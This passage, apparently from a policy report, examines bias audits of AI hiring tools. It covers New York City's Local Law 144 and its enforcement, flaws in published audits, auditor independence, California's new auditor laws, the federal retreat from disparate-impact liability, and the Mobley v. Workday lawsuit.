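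Null compliance also limits what can be inferred from the published results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. Employers with worse results had good reasons to withhold them, or to give the tool's score slightly less weight so that they no longer needed an audit. No federal agency had promised to protect employers from liability for what they published. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones, but the size of the difference is unknown.

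The 96% figure is compatible with the later finding by Gerchick and colleagues that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because an audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits with all 23 would include at least one such ratio.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent 18 months searching for audits because the city has no central register of them. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. They counted each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. Three of the eleven auditors produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). None of the audits covered only promotions.

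Even keeping copies of the audits was difficult, because some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have missed the yearly deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new audit somewhere else. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they could not show how the tool had treated anyone since.

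Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Pfizer, the retailer Burlington and others posted audits of HireVue's tools that probably drew on the same analyses. DCI had done all the duplicated audits. The city's rules on pooling data allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue would naturally assume that JetBlue's audit described JetBlue's applicants.

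Another 16% of the reports used test data, and for the remaining 9% the researchers couldn't identify the type. In at least one audit that used test data, the auditor had a computer generate random numbers and treated them as the tool's scores. Random scores don't depend on race or gender, so the groups differ only by chance. With 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, the impact ratio would be above 0.9 about 98% of the time, however badly the real tool treated women. This appears to conflict with the statute, which defines a bias audit as including a test of the tool. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. A third, also based only on test data, had a dashboard that could mark results green, yellow or red and marked them all green.

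Many audits were also incomplete or wrong. In 86% of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not identify the job, but the law doesn't require that information. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

In 41% of the breakdowns that contained a ratio below 0.8, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. Gerchick and colleagues saw fewer clear patterns in the other 59%, where the groups with the lower and higher rates both varied. Small groups probably account for some of this variation. Because of the variation, the pooling and the self-selection, the published audits can't be used to estimate how many hiring tools in New York disadvantage a particular group.

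### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods and findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and would presumably gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main points.

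The department relied mostly on complaints, so the state's auditors tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's general helpline, and reported problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

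The state's auditors also repeated the department's check of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had written a workbook for such investigations but hadn't used it, and it hadn't asked the city's technology office for help.

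The gap between 1 and 17 is strong evidence that the department was reading the audits superficially. It is weaker evidence of how many employers broke the law, because the 17 were potential violations that no one had fully investigated, and several could belong to the same company. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison excludes employers that hadn't published one. To find such employers, the state's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using automated tools. The department could have done the same, because the law allows it to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

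Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. The Comptroller's office found that such actions had been rare and that the department had not checked whether employers had fixed the problems.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, track each complaint, consult the technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits every year. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

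The department would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the violations the state's auditors had identified, though it might look at some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints does little about an employer that uses a tool secretly. Its applicants don't know there is anything to complain about. The lack of evidence of widespread violations is not very reassuring for the same reason, and also because the department had hardly looked and most of the test complaints had been misrouted.

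### What the city has done in 2026

The city has a more aggressive enforcer, but the rules are the same. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection early in 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

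Levine also spoke at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI, in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the administration's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. This strategy could well lead to action under Local Law 144, but most of the department's recent initiatives have concerned prices, fees and subscriptions. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's review as the notable development under the law.

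The official page for the rules, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, has only the version that took effect in July 2023. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027*, which covers July 2026 to June 2027, includes plans for horse-drawn cabs, self-storage and hidden fees but nothing on hiring tools. The department can propose rules that aren't on its agenda, as it did in 2022 with a schedule of fines under Local Law 144. For now, the rules don't forbid using random numbers as test data any more clearly than they did in 2023.

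### The case for the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that these figures were almost entirely secret before it. Hardly any of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed before the law took effect could point to published results. Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports from the law's first 16 months. Most of what researchers know about commercial bias audits, including their faults, comes from documents like these. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors and giving the public more information about the tools employers use.

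Supporters also compare automated tools with the people they replace. One commenter on the draft rules, who gave only the name Tim, described recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds, reject it on instinct and keep no record of the reason. No law makes employers publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters. If audits of software became too expensive, some employers might return to human screening, which is harder to check and may be more biased. This is a fair argument against very costly audits, but it does little to justify weak ones. Employers can also calculate selection rates for human decisions, so the comparison could equally justify extending the law to them.

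The lack of a pass mark can be defended. A low ratio may come from a handful of applicants, or from a requirement the job really needs. If 0.8 were a legal minimum, employers would have even more reason to pool their data, choose convenient test data or claim that their tools weren't covered. Without a threshold, they can at least report a bad result honestly. Publication was meant to work through pressure, with applicants avoiding employers whose tools had poor results and vendors improving their tools in response. But applicants can hardly apply that pressure when they can't find the audits, can't tell which jobs the figures describe, and have no right to an alternative.

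Some vendors overstate what their audits show. Gerchick and colleagues report that one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. No audit under this law could support that statement. Timko and Schmidt say only that employers may get clearer expectations if the city carries out its promises.

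Nobody has shown that the law reduces discrimination. Wright and colleagues think researchers can't find out whether it does, because they don't know which employers use these tools or how the tools performed before the law. If the law led a vendor to fix a bad model before its first audit, for example, the published figures wouldn't show the improvement.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, and several would cost little. Employers would file each audit with the enforcing agency in a standard format before using the tool, and the agency would keep every audit on a public website. This would stop new audits from overwriting old ones and end the hundreds of hours of searching for them. It wouldn't end null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would still file nothing. To fix that, the city would also have to make employers declare the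 tools they think are exempt and explain why.

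## Independence, payment and standards for auditors

New York's law disqualifies auditors who have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but it lets the company under audit choose the auditor and pay the fee. That company usually also decides which product the auditor examines and, where no law requires publication, whether anyone else sees the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore has a reason to be lenient.

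These arrangements can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 20 vendors each commission an accurate audit, and five of their tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If those five vendors keep their reports private, the public sees 15 audits and no low ratios. A vendor that sells ten assessments can get a similar result by limiting the audit to the best one.

### The HireVue audit

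The best-known dispute over an audit's scope and publicity concerns HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments that hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, as its auditor. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue relied heavily on interviews. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue's Lindsey Zuloaga says the auditors spoke to many people who deal with the system and listed possible problems, which HireVue then addressed one by one. One person worried that HireVue's facial analysis might work differently for people with head or face coverings and send more of their applications to human review. HireVue was also still testing how accents related to candidates' video scores.

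In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the audit's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who signed a legal agreement could read the eight-page report.

Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, read ORCAA's audit report and wrote in Fast Company that HireVue had misrepresented it (reposted in Low, 2021). He objects that HireVue's partial quotation and misleading phrasing made a narrow audit sound like proof that its many assessments were free of bias. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) describes a widespread accusation that the audit was a PR stunt. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) covered the audit together with the end of facial analysis, but HireVue had already decided to begin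 phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA did its work.

HireVue defended its press release and replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report available. ORCAA had already described its report as "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms," so the auditor and the critics agreed that the audit covered little. But people had to sign a legal agreement to read these limitations, and far more people would see only a headline about fairness. An auditor can reduce the risk of misleading publicity by reserving the right to approve any quotation from the report and to correct the client in public.

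In January 2023, HireVue (2023) hired a different firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms under New York's law. The law specified which ratios DCI had to calculate, so HireVue had less control over the scope, but it still chose the auditor.

### What auditors say about their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with New York's law between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors among them liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One compared the law to the first pancake, which is always bad but makes the later ones possible.

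The auditors had difficulty getting data, partly because of confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Some clients handed over full data only after the first results showed a problem. Others had never recorded race or gender and so concluded that their tools couldn't be biased.

Interviewees also described practices that would make an audit worthless. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because half of Americans are. If an auditor applies the same split to the people who passed, the impact ratio is exactly 1, no matter whom the tool selected. Another interviewee said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor said the firm would never do this, but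 readers of the published table could not tell if another firm had.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, which is hard to reconcile with the city's ban on auditors having a financial stake in the employer. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew. Two said the fee might compromise an auditor, while others saw no conflict in also advising the client. One argued that close cooperation produced better audits, because clients often had to improve their record-keeping before anyone could measure anything. Two interviewees who sold this kind of help refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice.

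The refusal to combine advising and auditing seems right. An auditor who has designed a client's bias checks will be judging their own work, and may lose the more profitable advisory contract by criticising the client. A client with poor records can hire one firm to put them in order and another to do the audit.

Competition between auditors can add to the pressure. In a 2013 paper, Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that testing stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New York's bias auditors face the same pressure, since a client can take its business elsewhere. An auditor who asks for job-by-job data may lose the work to one who accepts a single pooled table and charges less.

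### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a system look more closely examined, or fairer, than it is. A company can do this without falsifying anything, by commissioning a narrow audit and advertising it broadly, or by choosing a measure that its product is sure to pass.

One response is to rely on outside auditors who have no contract with the company they audit. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes them as independent groups that often represent the people a system affects. According to the article, companies rarely publish their internal audits and have often given out misleading information about their systems. Outside auditors with no contract can choose what to investigate and publish their findings without anyone's permission.

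Defenders of contracted audits usually argue that they let auditors examine data no outsider can see, and the evidence for this is strong. The job-by-job study of pymetrics and the search for a fairer lending model at Upstart both relied on access the companies granted, and neither could have been done by sending in invented résumés.

But this defence justifies the access, not the client's control over everything else. Pymetrics' contract with Northeastern protected its trade secrets without giving it a veto over the findings. If a company gives an auditor plenty of data but keeps the right to withhold the report, the public still has to trust the company almost as much as before.

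### How other trades deal with the conflict

Financial auditors have the same problem, since companies pay for their own audits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. The act created a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. It also prohibited auditors from selling those clients certain other services. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed contrasted this rule with the looser practice in New York. Under the act, the client still pays, but a committee of its directors, rather than its managers, hires the auditor.

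An experiment published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013 tested more directly whether payment matters, using pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The researchers introduced random assignment and checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, it is good evidence that honest reporting depends on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks the work.

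Raji and colleagues surveyed other audit trades in 2022 and used what they learned to propose reforms for algorithm audits. The table compares four of their proposals with American financial auditing and with the rules in New York City and California, where two new laws apply to auditors.

| Proposal | Financial audits | Algorithm audits in New York City and California |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit auditors | Accountants need a state licence | New York has no accreditation; California will register some auditors and offer others an optional state designation |
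| Create an oversight board | A national board inspects audit firms | Neither has a dedicated board, but a California agency will be able to investigate complaints |
| Assign auditors independently | No, the client's directors choose | No, the client chooses |
| Protect auditors legally | The law protects employees who report wrongdoing | California will protect auditors' employees who report misconduct, but not outsiders who test a system uninvited |

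The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit. The auditor can't sell related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit. The act also gives approved researchers a right to request data. These rules don't extend to ordinary hiring software.

Assigning auditors independently has the best experimental support of the proposals but has made the least progress. It would be fairly easy to try in New York, because every auditor there has to calculate the same ratios. The city could collect a standard fee from employers and pick each employer's auditor from a list.

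### Professional standards and certificates

Algorithm auditors can already follow several professional standards, though most are general and none is compulsory for New York's audits. One firm that Groves and colleagues interviewed used ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Accountants use it for reports on matters other than financial accounts. The standard requires the auditor to follow a code of ethics, gather enough evidence, and state the criteria and the level of assurance. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants also has standards for such reports and a code of conduct that covers independence.

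Other standards apply to the company rather than the auditor. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside bodies certify companies that comply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for AI risks, including harmful bias. A company can meet either standard and still have a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, because neither sets a minimum ratio.

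Individuals can also earn certificates in AI auditing, such as the one that ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, introduced in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The certificate is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't make its holder independent of a client. The general standards also don't specify how to make the most important choices in a bias audit, such as whether to pool jobs, how to treat applicants of unknown race and which cutoff to use, so two auditors could both follow ISAE 3000 and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

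### California's register of auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The stricter one, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

To register, auditors have to list their certifications, the state laws they audit against and the standards they use, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They don't have to pass an exam, and the register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. The law also sets rules for the work itself:

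- An auditor may not take a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while it lasts.
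- A firm may not assign anyone who had a major role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access.
- The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years.

An auditor's employees may report violations to the state attorney general, the labour commissioner or the agency, and the auditor may not stop them or retaliate. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement. It must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates them.

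The ban on auditing one's own work would affect firms that prepare a client's controls and then audit them. The employment rule is weaker than in an earlier version, which would have barred auditors from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after an audit, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law allows an auditor to accept a job with a client within days of finishing a favourable report, as long as nobody discussed the job beforehand.

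AB 1405 doesn't mention bias, but it could apply to some bias audits. It covers audits that examine the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an organisation needs to comply with state law. An audit of an employer's procedures for preventing discrimination could qualify if the employer needs those procedures to comply with California law. A table of impact ratios alone, produced to comply with New York City's law, probably wouldn't qualify, because it measures outcomes and serves another jurisdiction's law. The state agency may clarify this through regulations.

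Even where AB 1405 applies, the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. In a case like HireVue's, the auditor would have to state the audit's limits in writing, as ORCAA did, but the law doesn't regulate what the client tells the press.

### Voluntary verification

The companion law creates a state designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria and the procedures for suspending a designation. An organisation may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. It must also be free of the client's control and report to the state every year on its methods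 and any relevant changes in its funding.

No company has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary safety law that takes effect on January 1. The law doesn't exclude discrimination from the risks an organisation might assess, so a hiring vendor could presumably ask for a bias assessment. But its supporters have focused on the dangers of powerful AI systems. The working groups that will advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but they don't have to include experts in employment discrimination.

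The legislature also removed a provision that could have encouraged audit washing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) notes that SB 813, as it stood in 2025, would have given developers with a certified system a presumption against liability for harm. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The audits that states have recently required are also mostly about safety. According to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Illinois now requires yearly audits of the largest AI developers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that another new California law requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The firm also counts California as the third state with a verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

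### The arguments over the California laws

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed earlier versions of AB 1405 and of AB 1018, a bill to require audits of automated decision systems. In 2025 it and other business groups called AB 1405 premature, saying the field had too few qualified auditors and no accepted standards. In a letter about AB 1018, the groups led by CalChamber (2025) asked legislators to let companies assess themselves and predicted that existing auditors would "effectively" have a monopoly and charge inflated fees.

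The complaint about standards is well founded, as the errors in New York's published audits show. But it supports creating standards more than letting companies assess themselves, since a company's own staff would have no better standards to follow and more reason to be lenient. The fear of a monopoly is less convincing, because employers in New York can already choose from several auditors.

The chamber also doubted that the state could write good standards. The version of SB 813 that legislators considered in July 2026 would have given this job to a seven-member commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the chamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to draw on existing standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*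 (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because it expected California's rules to diverge from the national and international standards that other bodies were developing.

Auditors were less prominent in the debate. Eticas, the firm behind the Barcelona audit, registered its support for SB 813. Audit firms had made their case more fully in New York, where they told the city that independence would make audits more trustworthy and strengthen market incentives. They also stood to gain from a law that required employers to hire them. AB 1405 will give registered firms a further advantage by barring unregistered competitors from selling covered audits.

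## Discrimination law and the demand for audits

Outside New York City, few companies have to commission a bias audit. Many do anyway, because applicants can sue over a tool's effects whether or not anyone has measured them. An employer that finds a disparity in its own records can replace the tool before a plaintiff's expert finds it. If the employer is sued, it also has documents showing what it tested and how it responded to the results.

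Vendors also get audited because their customers ask about bias testing. A large employer shopping for hiring software often sends a questionnaire asking whether the vendor has tested for bias, who did the testing and what they found. One recent audit report can answer hundreds of these questionnaires. After a 2025 ruling against the software company Workday, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, advice to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, listed auditing vendors first among its recommended steps. Customers ask mainly because they fear being sued, so a change in discrimination law can affect auditors even if it doesn't mention them.

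### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in their guidance, regulations and enforcement. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Those workers could still sue, but they had to find a lawyer instead of relying on the agency to investigate. The loss was smaller for AI tools than it seems, because even before the order the EEOC had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

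The Justice Department went further in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that advises the executive branch on the law, concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it would make each step of a claim harder for the applicant:

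- The applicant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
- The employer needs only a reasonable business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless the applicant can show that they are arbitrary.
- An alternative must serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses.

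An employer has normally needed some evidence that a rule like the résumé tool's penalty for employment gaps relates to job performance. Under the opinion, a plausible argument that gaps suggest unreliability would probably be enough. If the dispute at Upstart over how much accuracy a fairer model may lose had been a hiring case, the last point would also have settled it, because a reasonable disagreement would have been enough for the company to win.

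The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and courts are free to reject it. It also does not address age discrimination. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) expect it to support a future attempt to have the Supreme Court reconsider its 1971 decision. Because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, the Court would have to narrow or strike down part of the statute as well as overrule the precedent.

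The EEOC's plan to rescind the federal guideline behind the four-fifths rule would also affect employers' defences. According to National Law Review, employers could still argue that a test is related to the job but would lose the recognised method of proving it. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow hiring to be analysed by race and sex. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report. New York's audits use the categories from that form, so the city might have to write its own list.

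### Lending since July 2026

The clearest rule change is in lending. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule rewriting Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. The new text, in force since July 21, states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. A neutral lending criterion now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

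The bureau mainly argues that the Act's wording prohibits unequal treatment but not unequal effects. It considers matching the regulation to the statute more important than people's reliance on the old reading. Its acting director, Russell Vought, gave a more political reason. He presented the rule as part of removing race-based policies from government, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

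The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent borrowers, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts had agreed on the old reading for about 50 years. Congress amended the Act several times in that time without rejecting that reading, and committee reports from the 1970s state that Congress intended an effects test. This is good evidence of what legislators meant. But when the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it relied partly on words in the Fair Housing Act that refer to the consequences of an action. The credit statute has no equally clear phrase, and the present Court gives more weight to a statute's text than to committee reports.

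The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside. In its complaint, filed in May 2026, the alliance argues that parts of the rule contradict the Act, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The bureau had received more than 60,000 comments. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the alliance's lawyers. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

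The legal weight of an auditor's finding now depends on the type of loan. An unexplained racial gap in mortgage approvals can still support a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers loans secured on a home. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but it can't repeal the Act. A borrower with a car loan, a credit card or a personal loan like those on Upstart's platform can either try to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading, which courts no longer have to defer to, or sue under state law. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes.

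An audit can also bear on intent. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, stresses that intentionally using proxies is still illegal. Suppose an auditor reports that one variable closely tracks race and adds almost nothing to a model's accuracy, and the lender keeps it. The law distinguishes knowing about an effect from intending it, but the lender would have to explain why it kept the variable.

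### State and European rules

Some state laws give companies a reason to test for bias, but the laws below do not require an outside audit.

| Law | Start date | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Not required |
| California's employment regulations | October 2025 | Not required, but can help or hurt an employer's defence |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Not mentioned |
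| EU AI Act's rules for hiring systems | December 2027 | The provider has to check for bias, but needs no outside auditor |

Colorado has retreated the furthest. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers and lenders would also have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. The law presumed that a company that met its requirements had taken reasonable care, which would have given companies a strong reason to hire an auditor. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care, the programmes and the assessments. Companies will still have to tell people when an automated system contributes to an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a way to correct wrong data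 and ask for human review. The state attorney general's detailed rules are still pending.

California's regulations prohibit automated hiring systems that discriminate, whether intentionally or in effect. They treat an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, the results and the employer's response. An audit alone therefore does not protect an employer, and one that ignores a bad result may be worse off than one that acts on it. The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which auditors and plaintiffs can use.

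Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Employers also have to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. The law doesn't mention audits, but an employer can hardly know whether it is complying without measuring whether its AI has a discriminatory effect.

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. The provider must examine its training data for possible biases, manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and inform the workers and candidates it affects. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance,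 so the Act creates more work for consultants than for independent auditors.

### Mobley v. Workday

The case that vendors and their customers are watching most closely began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

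The court first had to decide whether a vendor could be liable. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims continue.

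In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over from across the country to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she allowed an allegation to proceed that the software filters people by proxies such as employment gaps, which could affect people with disabilities or illnesses, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans for procedural reasons.

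The latest ruling came in early July. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of the court's decisions, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The age claim has become especially useful to the plaintiffs because the Justice Department's opinion does not address it.

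The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has yet decided whether its tools discriminate.

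Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This last comparison is weak evidence that the features are fair, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The question is whether older applicants failed more often than younger ones, which their own accounts can't show.

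A stronger argument is that the dispute covers three features built by two different companies, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. If so, the court may have to look at employers one at a time. But this argument creates a problem for vendors that sell audited software, because if a tool behaves differently for every customer, each customer can learn very little from an audit that pools them all.

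The agency ruling matters to auditors because, unlike New York's law, it gives vendors, who can retrain their models, a reason to test them. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and the plaintiffs cite testimony that its recruiting software handled over 356 million applications in 2024. A vendor facing claims on that scale has far more at stake than an employer facing a New York fine of $1,500 a day.

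### When the audit becomes evidence

An audit can also help a plaintiff. A report showing an impact ratio of 0.6 provides much of the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the auditor also found a fairer model that worked just as well, and the employer didn't adopt it, the report supports the third step too. This is why some companies' lawyers have preferred not to know, as Liz O'Sullivan complained before New York's law took effect. But not knowing is no defence to a claim that doesn't require intent, and a plaintiff's expert may be able to calculate the same ratio from the employer's records. Avoiding an audit mostly helps a company if its rejected applicants never suspect discrimination.

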